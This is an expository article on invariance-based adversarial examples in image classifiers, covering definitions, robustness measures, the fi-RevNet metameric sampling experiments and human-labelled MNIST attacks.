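# Invariance-based adversarial examples: when an input's meaning changes and the model's output does not

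## What an invariance-based adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, date the research to 2004, when spam filters proved easy to fool with small edits that left an e-mail readable. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, credit much of the later interest to that work's pairs of images, which looked almost identical to a person but which a classifier put in different classes.

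A model can also fail in the opposite way, by still labelling a picture 3 after someone has altered it so that people read it as an 8. The name "invariance-based adversarial example" for such an input comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). At about the same time, Tang, Huang and colleagues described the same failure in *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018). They borrowed the statistical term for a false positive, Type I error, because the model keeps reporting a 3 that is no longer there. In their terms, the familiar attack, which makes a model miss a 3 that is still there, produces a Type II error, or false negative.

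### Classifiers, oracles and distances

A classifier takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. For a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, x is a list of 784 brightness values (28 rows of 28 pixels) and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the network's decision, f(x), is the class with the highest logit.

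The literature judges whether a decision is wrong by comparing it with an oracle, O, a function that gives the correct label of any input. For digits and photographs, the oracle is in practice a group of people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed altered digits to 40 people and accepted a new label when at least 70% of the answers agreed on it. The oracle also covers far more inputs than any dataset. People can read a digit in a shape that no training set contains, and altered images often have such shapes.

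The size of a change to an image is separate from its effect on the image's meaning. Researchers measure size with a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two images into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that differ. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 is a change of size 0.3 in ℓ∞, 8.4 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning 20 black pixels white is a change of size 1 in ℓ∞, about 4.5 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ0. Redrawing the 20 pixels is the larger change under ℓ∞ but the smaller one under the other two measures, so what counts as a small change depends on the norm. The perturbation radius, ε, is the size of the largest change an attacker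 may make, and the inputs within that distance of x form a ball around it.

### Sensitivity-based examples and the defences against them

The familiar attack now has a short definition. Start from an input x that the model and the oracle label alike. In the version of Tramèr and colleagues, an input x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if

- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the prediction has changed, and
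- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the alteration stays within the radius.

Older papers use the term "perturbation-based" for the same thing. Neither condition mentions the correct label of x′, so the definition assumes that no alteration within ε changes what people see. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption a separate condition, O(x′) = O(x). Most work leaves it out because a program can check a distance millions of times during a search, but nobody can have people judge every candidate.

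The usual measure of a model's robustness makes the same assumption. Robust error is the share of test inputs x, with label y, for which some change Δ of size at most ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Both measures use the original image's label y, even if the change makes the image look like something else.

Two families of defence are meant to reduce this error. Adversarial training runs the attack during training. A program searches within ε of each training image for an altered version that the current model gets wrong, then trains the model on that version with the original label. Because the model changes at every step, the search must restart each time. Rauter and colleagues, for instance, attacked 1,000 digit images per round with ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞.

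Certification replaces the search with a proof that the model assigns the same label to every point in the ball around a given input. For a digit image, that can be more than 10²⁰⁰ points, according to *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025). If the proof succeeds, no attack within the radius can change the prediction. If it fails, the model may still be robust, because the proof method may be too weak to show it.

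A certificate guarantees that f's prediction is constant over the ball. This is stronger evidence than a failed attack, because a better one might still succeed. But the certificate is evidence only about f, and the constant prediction is correct throughout the ball only if the oracle's label is constant there too.

### Two definitions of the invariance-based kind

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* approached the subject through the network's internal computations, using pre-images. The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. It can be taken at an intermediate layer, at the logits or at the decision. The inputs that share x's activations at a layer are a subset of those that share its logits, which are a subset of those that share its decision, because the network computes the logits from the layer's activations and the decision from the logits.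 Agreement at a later stage does not guarantee agreement at an earlier one. For example, the logits (2, 5, 1) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) differ, but both give the middle class the highest score.

Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 definition applies at any of these stages. Let G be the output of a chosen layer, the logits, or the decision. An input x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example for a legitimate test input x if an algorithm produced x′ from x, G(x′) = G(x), and O(x′) ≠ O(x). An example at an early layer is also one at the logits and at the decision, so an earlier match is a stronger finding. The definition doesn't limit the distance between x and x′, so it includes the ImageNet photographs of unrelated things that give a classifier identical outputs.

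A year later Tramèr and colleagues narrowed the term. They considered only the decision, and for a correctly classified x they required that

- f(x′) = f(x), so the predicted class is the same,
- O(x′) ≠ O(x), and O(x′) is not "un-labelable", and
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bound is needed because unrelated inputs often get the same predicted class. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of 10,000 test digits right, and one of its 100 errors is an ordinary 3 that it labels 8. This 3 has the same predicted class as every 8 that the model gets right, but a different true label. Without a bound, it would count as an invariance-based example for each of those 8s, even though nobody has altered anything and the 3 is just one of the classifier's ordinary errors. The earlier requirement that an algorithm produce x′ from x does not really exclude this case, since a program that looks up a known error and returns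 it is also an algorithm. The problem hardly arises when the definition compares logits, because ten or a thousand real-valued scores would have to match exactly, and those of two unrelated photographs will practically never do so by accident. A useful definition therefore needs either a strict match or a bound on the distance, and the two papers differ on this because they study different stages of the network.

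If every change within ε preserved the correct label, invariance-based examples could exist only outside the ε-ball, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that the two failures would then be well separated. The definition of sensitivity-based examples relies on this assumption, but even one invariance-based example inside the ball refutes it, at least for that input and radius. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered are examples inside the ball, including a 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to 20 pixels.

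### What the un-labelable class excludes

In the 2020 definition, the oracle can return any of the classifier's classes or ⊥, a "garbage class" for inputs that people would not put in any of them. The 2019 oracle had no ⊥, so it assigned a class to every point of the input space.

Suppose someone overwrites a picture of a 3 with random static. People no longer see a digit, but a ten-way classifier has no output for "none of these", so it must assign the static to one of the ten classes, and may well do so with a high score. If its output is 3, the predicted class is unchanged while the oracle's answer has gone from "3" to "no digit". Without the exclusion, the static would therefore qualify as an invariance-based adversarial example, given a large enough radius.

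Confident labels for noise are a poor test of invariance, though they are a defect that anyone who deploys a classifier on unfiltered input has to deal with. A classifier that cannot abstain will mislabel every such image whatever it has learned, so the error doesn't show whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5. Excluding these images limits the term to altered inputs that the model mislabels even though the correct label is one of its classes. It also makes the attacker's task harder, because smudging a digit until nobody can read it does not count.

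### Semantic changes and nuisance changes

A classifier needs some invariance. A digit classifier should give the same output whether the strokes are thick or thin, upright or slanted, and most of the skill in recognising anything is ignoring such differences. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* uses the oracle O to distinguish the changes a model should ignore from those it should not. A change Δ to an input x is a nuisance change if O(x + Δ) = O(x), and a semantic change if O(x + Δ) ≠ O(x). Which changes are semantic depends on the task. Slant is a nuisance when reading postcodes, but it may be what matters most when identifying a writer by their handwriting.

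In a simple enough model, we can separate exactly the changes that alter the correct label from those that don't. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a setting in which the correct label is proportional to the input's position along a single direction θ. A change to the input therefore alters the label if and only if it has a component along θ. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so the experiments need human labellers.

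In these terms, sensitivity-based examples exploit a model's response to nuisance changes, while invariance-based examples exploit its lack of response to semantic ones. The definitions differ on cases where the label and the prediction both change but the model is still wrong, such as when a 3 turns into an 8 and the model's answer moves from 3 to 5. Under the two conditions of Tramèr and colleagues, this is a sensitivity-based example if it lies within ε. Under the stricter wording of Jacobsen and colleagues, it is neither kind.

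Tang and colleagues use a small constructed example to explain how both faults can arise in one classifier. Each input has three features, and the oracle decides its label from features 1 and 2. Features 1 and 3 also separate the classes perfectly in the training data, and the classifier has learned to use those, with 100% training accuracy. Because it relies on the unnecessary feature 3, moving an input along that feature changes the prediction but not the true label. It is also missing feature 2, so moving an input along that feature changes the true label but not the prediction. Making the classifier ignore feature 3 would not make it use feature 2, and Tang and colleagues suspect that it could even make the failure to use feature 2 easier to exploit.

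The linear case supports the view that the faults are separate. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that computes its scores by multiplying the input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any input, so it limits how much a change to the input can change the scores. The matrix's null space is the set of all input changes that leave the scores the same, because the matrix maps them to zero. A matrix can stretch some inputs greatly and also have a large null space, and reducing the stretch does not change the null space.

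### One error, two starting points

Both kinds of attack end at an input on which the model and the oracle disagree, but they start from different places. Suppose each input is a number whose true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, but a trained model has its boundary at 0.3 instead. The model and the oracle disagree between 0 and 0.3, where the true label is "positive" and the model outputs "negative".

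The point 0.2 lies in that stretch. Moving there from −0.1, which the model correctly labels negative, crosses the true boundary but not the model's, so 0.2 is an invariance-based example. Moving there from 0.4, which the model correctly labels positive, crosses the model's boundary but not the true one, so 0.2 is a sensitivity-based example. The model is wrong at 0.2 in both cases, but the type of example depends on the starting point. The same holds with more than two classes. A picture that people read as an 8 and a model labels 3 is invariance-based relative to a correctly labelled 3 and sensitivity-based relative to a correctly labelled 8. Mu and Lim encounter a related ambiguity in the standard definition, where either image could count as the adversarial one if a model gets a test image wrong and a neighbouring image right.

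Since the starting point matters, so does the choice of what to compare the new prediction with. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in the literature by this choice and found three: the old prediction, the old true label and the new true label. Applied to the number line, with a radius large enough for every move, they give these verdicts:

| Move | Prediction | True label | Error, against the old prediction? | Error, against the old true label? | Error, against the new true label? |
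|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.2 | positive → negative | stays positive | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.1 to 0.2 | stays negative | negative → positive | no | no | yes |
| −0.1 to 0.35 | negative → positive | negative → positive | yes | yes | no |

The middle row is the invariance-based example, and the model's output counts as an error only when compared with the new true label. In the bottom row, the model responds correctly to a real change, but its output counts as an error under both comparisons with the original input. Diochnos and colleagues state that all three definitions agree if the model is right about the original inputs and nearby inputs share the same true label. They recommend comparing with the new label by default because nearby inputs are not guaranteed to share a true label in general.

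The recommendation has a drawback, which follows from a distinction in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). "Exact in the ball" risk compares each prediction in the ball with the truth at that point, while "constant in the ball" risk compares them all with the truth at the centre. Exact risk requires the oracle everywhere in the ball, whereas constant risk requires only one label per test input, which the dataset already contains. However, constant risk can be positive even for a perfect classifier.

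On the number line, a faulty model can have higher robust accuracy than a correct one. Suppose the test set consists of −0.1 and 0.8, and ε is 0.4. The faulty model classifies everything from −0.5 to 0.3 as negative and everything from 0.4 to 1.2 as positive. Its robust accuracy is 100%, and a certificate of that robustness would be valid. A model with the correct boundary, at 0, changes its answer inside the ball around −0.1, so its robust accuracy is 50%. Widening the radius makes the problem worse. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that once the ball covers the whole input space, the classifier with the least constant-in-the-ball risk is one that gives the same answer to everything. No sensitivity-based attack can succeed against a classifier that always answers 3, but every other digit is an invariance-based example for it in the unbounded sense.

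Tang and colleagues anticipate the objection that invariance-based adversarial examples might only redescribe ordinary ones, if an ordinary attack on a correctly labelled 8 can produce the same 8 that the model labels 3. They reply that the ordinary attack would need a different starting image, which the definition does not allow. This reply is rather formal on its own, but the test set of −0.1 and 0.8 shows why the starting point matters. No correctly labelled positive input in that set lies within 0.4 of the faulty stretch, so an attack from the positive side cannot reach it. An attack from the negative side reaches it but records no error, so someone finds the mistake only by checking the true label of the altered input.

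Errors can also be one-sided in high dimensions. Jacobsen and colleagues considered a classifier that must tell apart two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, but measures a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates. This partial length cannot exceed the full length, so with a threshold between the two radii, the classifier can mistake outer points for inner ones but never the reverse. An attacker can create a sensitivity-based example by moving a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ten coordinates the classifier ignores, until the prediction flips to "inner". An attacker can create an invariance-based example by taking a point on the inner sphere and adding length in the same ten coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, while the prediction remains "inner". Sensitivity-based attacks on inner points fail, as do invariance-based attacks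 on outer points, so an evaluation that used only one attack on one class could find no errors.

Tang and colleagues produced a similar fault by training. Their network had 90 hidden units for inputs of 100 dimensions, too few for its output to depend on every direction. After 64 million training samples, it misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 new points. Yet changing inputs only along the ten directions that did not affect the output moved points from the inner sphere to the outer one. They add that sensitivity-based examples are hard to find for this network. This may be due more to the search than to the network, because in the similar task of Jacobsen and colleagues, every outer point has a sensitivity-based example if the attacker can move freely along the sphere.

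## Unrelated images that give a classifier the same output

To show that a classifier ignores something important, a researcher needs two images with different content and the same output. Such pairs are hard to find systematically in ordinary networks, because the layers discard information about the image, so nobody can work back from a set of logits to the images that produce them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Jens Behrmann, Richard Zemel and Matthias Bethge, uses a classifier that discards nothing until its last step. The researchers could run it backwards from any output, and they found images of unrelated things that it gives the same 1,000 logits.

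### A classifier that runs backwards

The team's network, the fully invertible RevNet or fi-RevNet, has as many outputs as inputs. Every image has an output of its own, and every output leads back to one image. Invertible networks commonly get this property from building blocks known as coupling blocks. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, describe the simplest kind, which splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

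- y₁ = x₁
- y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁)

where t is any function. Because x₁ passes through unchanged, the inverse can compute t(x₁) again and subtract it. If t squares its input, for instance, the block turns (2, 5) into (2, 9), and the inverse recovers the 5 by taking 4 from 9. The function t can be a whole neural network, since the inverse never has to undo t itself. If the two parts exchange roles from one block to the next, a stack of blocks can transform the entire input and still be reversible.

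The i-RevNet, an earlier invertible classifier, ended with a conventional final step that reduced its many activations to a few class scores. The fi-RevNet omits this step and, for C classes, uses its first C outputs as the logits. Its output for an image x is therefore F(x) = (z_s, z_n), where z_s contains the logits and z_n the remaining outputs.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With 1,000 classes, z_s takes up 1,000 of the outputs and z_n the other 149,528, none of which affects the decision. The paper calls the z_n outputs nuisance variables. That name fits how the network uses them, but it is accurate only if changing them never alters the correct label, which the experiments test.

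The fi-RevNet was a respectable classifier for 2018, though not a leading one. These images would mean little if it were a poor one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its top-1 error was 29.5%, meaning that it gave the highest score to a wrong class for 29.5% of the validation images. Two ordinary networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, have errors of about 29% and 30%, and the deeper ResNet-50 has an error about five percentage points lower.

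### Exchanging the ignored variables

The team's attack, metameric sampling, needs no search. It takes two images and works as follows:

1. Run the first image, x, through the network and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run the second image, x̃, through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z̃_n.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards, which gives a new image, x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

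The new image, x_met, has the same logits as x by construction, and therefore the same class probabilities, since the network computes them from the logits alone. Its appearance has to be determined by experiment. If the logits held everything that matters to the label, x_met would show the same kind of object as x, perhaps with the lighting or background of x̃. If it shows the object in x̃ instead, it is an invariance-based adversarial example for x, with matching logits.

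A spliced output might not correspond to any realistic image. According to the paper, this would not happen if z_s and z_n were statistically independent across the data. Taking the logits from one random image and the nuisance variables from another produces pairs with the distribution p(z_s)p(z_n). If the two parts are independent, this product equals their joint distribution in real data, p(z_s, z_n), so running the network backwards on these pairs yields images that follow the data distribution.

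But under that condition the attack would also fail, because its images would be ordinary draws from the data and the classifier would be right about them as often as about any other image. Suppose a dataset contains only 3s and 8s, and both z_s and z_n reveal which digit an image shows. In real images the two parts always agree. Splicing them at random makes them disagree about half the time, producing combinations that never occur in the data, such as the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of an 8. So when metameric sampling produces many images whose content contradicts their logits, the two parts were not independent, and the images lie outside the data distribution. This is consistent with the paper's abstract, which presents adversarial examples in general as a way to reveal errors under a shift in distribution. The images are still valid examples under the paper's definition,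 but they don't show how often a classifier will fail on unaltered photographs.

### Spheres, digits and photographs

The first test used points instead of pictures so that a formula could serve as the oracle. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the task, which is to classify points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Jacobsen's team made it much easier by using 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10 rather than 1 and 1.3. Their fi-RevNet classified all the training and validation points correctly.

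They then looked at a plane through a data point and a metameric sample made from it. In this plane they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, multiplying its length by ten, without changing the prediction. Only a point's length determines its label here, so a classifier with a perfect score on 100-dimensional data failed to detect changes in length along some directions. Random test points did not reveal this fault, presumably because they almost never lie in those directions.

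The team also trained a second classifier on the nuisance variables alone, and its output did change between the spheres in the same plane. But the comparison favors the second classifier, because the team built the plane to attack only the first one, by holding the logits fixed and changing the nuisance variables. Changing the logits while holding the nuisance variables fixed would not change the second classifier's output, since it uses only the nuisance variables. The comparison does show that the information about length was still present in the nuisance variables, which the first classifier does not use for its decision.

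The same was true of MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. The spliced images showed the digit whose nuisance variables were used, while the network still output the digit whose logits were used. A classifier trained on the nuisance variables alone even made fewer errors than the network did using the logits. This shows that z_s and z_n were not independent. The logits identify nearly every digit correctly, so variables independent of them would contain almost no information about the digit, and a classifier using those variables would be wrong about nine times in ten.

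For photographs, the team could produce an image with nearly any content and nearly any set of logits. One of the paper's figures shows a validation image beside a row of pictures with the content of other classes, and the fi-RevNet gives all of them the same 1,000 probabilities. No function of the logits could tell these pictures apart, so the remaining scores cannot hint at the right answer as they may in an ordinary misclassification, which involves only the top class. The paper attributes this to the standard cross-entropy training loss, which does not require the logits to depend on everything relevant to the label.

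### Are invertible networks to blame?

The reading notes *Adversarial Examples* (2019) praise the use of reversible networks but object that the analysis holds only for fully reversible ones, which people rarely use in practice. The pictures might be an artefact of running a network backwards on a computer, or the fault might be real but occur only in this kind of network.

The first worry has some basis. Behrmann and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, list its robustness analysis among the uses of invertible networks that rely on exact inversion, and they show that inversion can fail in practice. Some coupling blocks multiply part of their input as well as adding to it. If each block multiplies a number by 0.1, ten blocks shrink it by a factor of ten billion. The reverse pass then has to enlarge it by the same factor, which also enlarges the rounding errors.

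Behrmann and colleagues trained classifiers of both kinds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The purely additive network reached 89.7% test accuracy and could reconstruct its inputs with a small error. The network that also multiplied was nearly as accurate, at 89.1%, but its reconstruction error was infinite. A user could not have detected this failure from the accuracy. Adding a penalty during training fixed the problem and raised accuracy slightly, to 89.5%.

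A failed inversion would not easily produce the evidence in the 2018 paper, though. The failures that Behrmann and colleagues show contain pixels with infinite or undefined values, and rounding errors are unlikely to produce a clean picture of another object. The inverse only proposes candidate images, and anyone can check a candidate by running it forwards through the network and comparing its logits with the intended ones.

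Answering the second worry requires evidence from ordinary networks, and some already existed for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a conventional network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But they found a plane in which it classified the whole circle cut from the outer sphere as "inner". In that plane, multiplying any correctly classified point on the inner circle by 1.3 produces an invariance-based example. The network also confidently labelled some points more than 2 units from the origin as "inner".

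A simpler network in the same work shows how this happens. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by its own coefficient α, and classifies the point as "inner" if the sum is below 1. For perfect accuracy, every coefficient must lie between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. If one is 0.5, the inner point on that axis scores 0.5 and the outer point scores 0.5 × 1.69 = 0.845, so the network classifies both as "inner". After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points even though most of its 500 coefficients were outside this range, because on a typical point the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. With 50 million training points, all the coefficients were within the range, so in this case more data removed the fault.

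However, these failures involve only the classifier's decision, since the scores differ (0.5 and 0.845). Metameric sampling also keeps the logits fixed, but the team had to search for images with matching logits on an ordinary network.

### Matching the logits of an ordinary network

The paper also tested a ResNet-152, an ordinary 152-layer classifier, trained on ImageNet. Starting from one image, the team adjusted its pixels over 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its logits and those of an unrelated image. They used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, and set no limit on how far the pixels could move. As with the fi-RevNet, images of one thing took on the logits of another. The paper concludes that the failure is not limited to invertible networks.

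The method derives from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), which calls the resulting images feature adversaries. The paper's program alters a source image so that its activations at a chosen layer approach those of a guide image, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, an altered picture of a car still looks like the same car but has almost the same activations as a photograph of a dog.

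In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the program targeted FC7, a late layer with 4,096 activations in a network called CaffeNet. CaffeNet gave none of the altered images the source's class and gave 95% of them the guide's class. When the program attacked other networks, 97% to 100% of the altered images received the guide's class. At FC7, the distance to the guide's activations fell to an average of 12% of the original, so the match was close but not exact. Networks that the program had not attacked misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

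Sabour and colleagues also repeated the procedure on untrained networks. In a CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, which avoid stretching some directions more than others, the remaining distance at FC7 was again 12%. With ordinary random weights, it was 26%. Training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their method did worse on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, where they sometimes had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

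The ResNet-152 result partly answers the objection, because it shows that a widely used type of network, with no inverse and no designated nuisance variables, can give very similar scores to pictures with very different content. But the match is approximate, and the paper doesn't report how large a difference in logits remained after the 3,000 steps. By definition, an invariance-based example at the logits requires strict equality, which the evidence shows for the fi-RevNet but not for the ResNet. An approximate match can still keep the decision the same, but that is unremarkable for unrelated images with no bound on the distance between them. The search also can't show what the ResNet does with the information its logits leave out, whereas the classifier trained on nuisance variables did show this for the fi-RevNet.

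The type of an adversarial example depends on its starting point. If the program alters a photograph of a cat until the network gives it the same logits as an image of a lorry, and the picture still shows the cat, the network looks too invariant relative to the lorry and too sensitive relative to the original cat. If the pixels hardly changed, calling the network too sensitive is at least as natural as calling it too invariant.

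In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their activations in a ResNet-50, at the layer just before the logits, would match those of a target image. In ordinary networks, small changes to the pixels could bring the activations close to the target's, and the altered image tended to look almost identical to the one it started from.

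The same ambiguity affects the fi-RevNet's photographs. A spliced picture differs from the image that supplied its nuisance variables only in the 1,000 logits. If the network responds strongly to tiny changes in the pixels, a tiny change is enough to replace those logits, and the picture will still look like its donor. Invertible classifiers can be that sensitive. In the additive CIFAR-10 network of Behrmann and colleagues, which had no penalty, a small change to an input could grow by a factor of up to about 4,400 on its way to the output. The photographs alone are therefore not enough to distinguish excessive invariance from excessive sensitivity. The spheres are better evidence for invariance, because the prediction stayed the same along a whole path from one sphere to the other. The digits also support it, because the second classifier found class information that the decision was not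 using.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated their search on ResNet-50s adversarially trained under an ℓ2 bound, which helps separate the two explanations. To match the target's activations on these networks, the search had to turn the starting image into something that resembled the target, and it could not get close without changes much larger than the radius used in training. Adversarial training directly penalises only sensitivity, yet it eliminated the matches between unrelated images that needed only small changes. This suggests that much of what the ResNet-152 check found was sensitivity to small changes in the starting image, which looks like invariance when the result is compared with the target.

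The comparison is inexact because Engstrom and colleagues matched the layer before the logits, while Jacobsen's team matched the logits. In a ResNet-50, that layer has 2,048 activations, which the last layer reduces to at most 1,000 logits. The activations can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. A network could give unrelated images different activations but the same logits, and a search that matches activations would not find such pairs.

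## Changing a digit within the radius a model is trained to ignore

Showing that a constant prediction within a radius can be a fault requires altering an image within that radius until people put it in a different class. Jacobsen and colleagues first did this for handwritten digits in a 2019 workshop paper. A year later the same five researchers, now listed as Tramèr and colleagues, extended the work with a larger radius and digits that one of them had altered by hand.

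### Why MNIST

The team acknowledged that MNIST is usually a poor dataset for studying adversarial examples because, unlike in photographs, nearly all its pixels are close to black or white and its classes are easy to separate. But studying excessive robustness requires a robust model, and MNIST was the only image dataset on which researchers had made models robust within sizeable radii. Many considered MNIST close to solved. Digits also suit an attack that compares images pixel by pixel, because they are centred and have plain backgrounds.

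One simple defence rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, before the model classifies the image. This hardly reduces accuracy, since most pixels are already near 0 or 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.4 can then achieve almost nothing, because a black pixel raised to 0.4 is rounded back to 0. But a person can easily see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a 1 and a 4 become the same image after rounding, so any classifier that receives the rounded image must give both the same label.

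### Changing a few pixels completely

For an image x with label y, the ideal attack would find the smallest change that gives x another valid label. Tramèr and colleagues write its size as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

where O is the oracle and ⊥ its answer for images that show no digit. Nobody can compute this minimum, because O stands for people's judgement. The attack approximates it with images that people have already labelled, namely the training set. The version for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, works as follows:

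1. Collect the training images whose label differs from that of x, leaving out the 20% of training images that are least typical.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, shearing (slanting) it by up to 20% and resizing it by up to 50%.
3. Pick the version that differs from x in the fewest pixels.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 in brightness, and divide them into regions by spectral clustering, a standard method of grouping related points.
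5. Apply every possible subset of these regions to x, which gives a set of candidate images.
6. Rank the candidates with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce digits of a given class and can estimate how plausible an image is as a member of that class.

The transformations in step 2 matter because strokes are only a few pixels wide, so two digits of the same shape differ in most of their stroke pixels if they are a few pixels out of line. A search without alignment would mostly measure differences in position. The transformations are limited to preserve the label. A 3 turned by 20 degrees is still a 3, but half a turn would make a 6 into a 9. The team checked in the human study that the labels were preserved and left out any candidate whose label had changed.

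Steps 4 to 6 remove changes that don't affect the label. In the paper's worked example, x is an 8 and the nearest image after alignment is a 3. The differences form three regions, which gives eight subsets, but only one region affects the label. The best candidate changes only that region. Another candidate also turns the 8 into a 3 but adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and a third fails to produce a 3. On average, this trimming halved the number of changed pixels.

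The successful examples differed from their originals in a median of 25 pixels and a mean of 25.9, or about 3% of the image. The attack minimises the number of changed pixels but has no fixed limit. The team's test of ordinary ℓ0 robustness allowed 25 changed pixels, so at least half of the successful examples were within that radius.

### Changing many pixels slightly

The ℓ∞ attack is simpler, with no clustering or ranking. It uses the same transformed training images but searches only target classes that the team had found to give convincing results. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4. The program then interpolates x towards the chosen target, moving each pixel independently by up to ε. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel that is white in the target rises to 0.3, a white pixel that is black in the target falls to 0.7, and a pixel that differs by only 0.1 can match the target exactly. The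 attack always uses its full budget.

For comparison, the team built an image editor that allows changes to individual pixels but enforces the norm bound. One author used it to alter 50 random test digits until, in that author's judgment, the class had changed.

### The human study

The 40 evaluators each labelled 100 digits. Half were unaltered MNIST digits and half were random picks from the altered ones. The unaltered digits served as a check on the evaluators. All of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 clean images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so carelessness cannot explain much of the disagreement about the altered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of a digit's answers agreed on a new label. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

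| Norm and radius | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, no fixed radius | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The figures of 55% and 21% are probably too high for the 70% threshold. According to the 2020 paper, 55 of the 100 ℓ0 digits reached the threshold for a new label, 34 reached it for the original label and 18 reached it for neither, which adds up to 107. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 instead of 21 for the ℓ∞ attack, although its table lists 55% and 21%. The higher figures may come from a looser rule the team used for testing models, which sorted the digits by the most common answer, with no threshold. If so, the success rates at the 70% threshold are 48% and 14%.

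A digit's result could also depend on very few people. In the 2019 study, 40 evaluators made about 2,000 judgements of 200 altered digits, or roughly ten per digit. If a digit had ten answers, a fourth dissent would make it fail. The result for any one digit is therefore uncertain, but this uncertainty could not produce a rate like 88% if the digits had kept their original meaning.

At ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the author working by hand succeeded on 88%, so the program can fail on a digit even when its label changes somewhere in the ball. At ε = 0.3, the author did only slightly better than the program, so most digits may keep their label within that radius, or at least be hard to change.

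The effect of the radius on contrast may explain part of the jump from 26% to 88%. To hide a white stroke, an attacker can darken it by ε and lighten the black pixels around it by ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. This is 0.4 when ε is 0.3, but only 0.2 when ε is 0.4. At 0.5, the attacker could turn any digit into uniform grey. New strokes also become easier to see, since their brightness on a black background can rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

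Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to attack than others, and concluded that it may be difficult to set one radius that suits a whole dataset.

### Why people have to check the result

The program has the labels of the starting image and the target, but it cannot determine which of the two people will see in the result. The ℓ0 attack succeeds, meaning people see the target, about half the time. Always assigning the original label would therefore mislabel a large share of the images, as would always assigning the target's. The generative model can't reliably settle the label either, because it is another network trained on the same digits and may make mistakes of its own. Rauter and colleagues reused the attack and found the algorithm's labels unreliable, so they had ten people label 500 of its images and took the most common answer for each.

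Labelling of this kind requires too many human answers to repeat throughout a search. The team's ℓ∞ test of sensitivity used 100 steps, so having ten people label the image after each step would take 1,000 answers for a single digit. Tramèr and colleagues therefore asked people to label images only at the end, and made one set of altered digits for all the models they wanted to test. The computation was also slow, because aligning the training images took minutes per example, although the team had not tried to speed it up.

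The attack uses no information about any model, so that the same set of images can test all of them. It succeeds when the oracle's label changes, but the resulting image is an invariance-based adversarial example only for models that keep the original label. In the 2020 paper, the defended models agreed with people's new labels less often than an undefended model did. An attack tailored to each model's weaknesses might find more errors, so these images cannot show that a model is free of excessive invariance.

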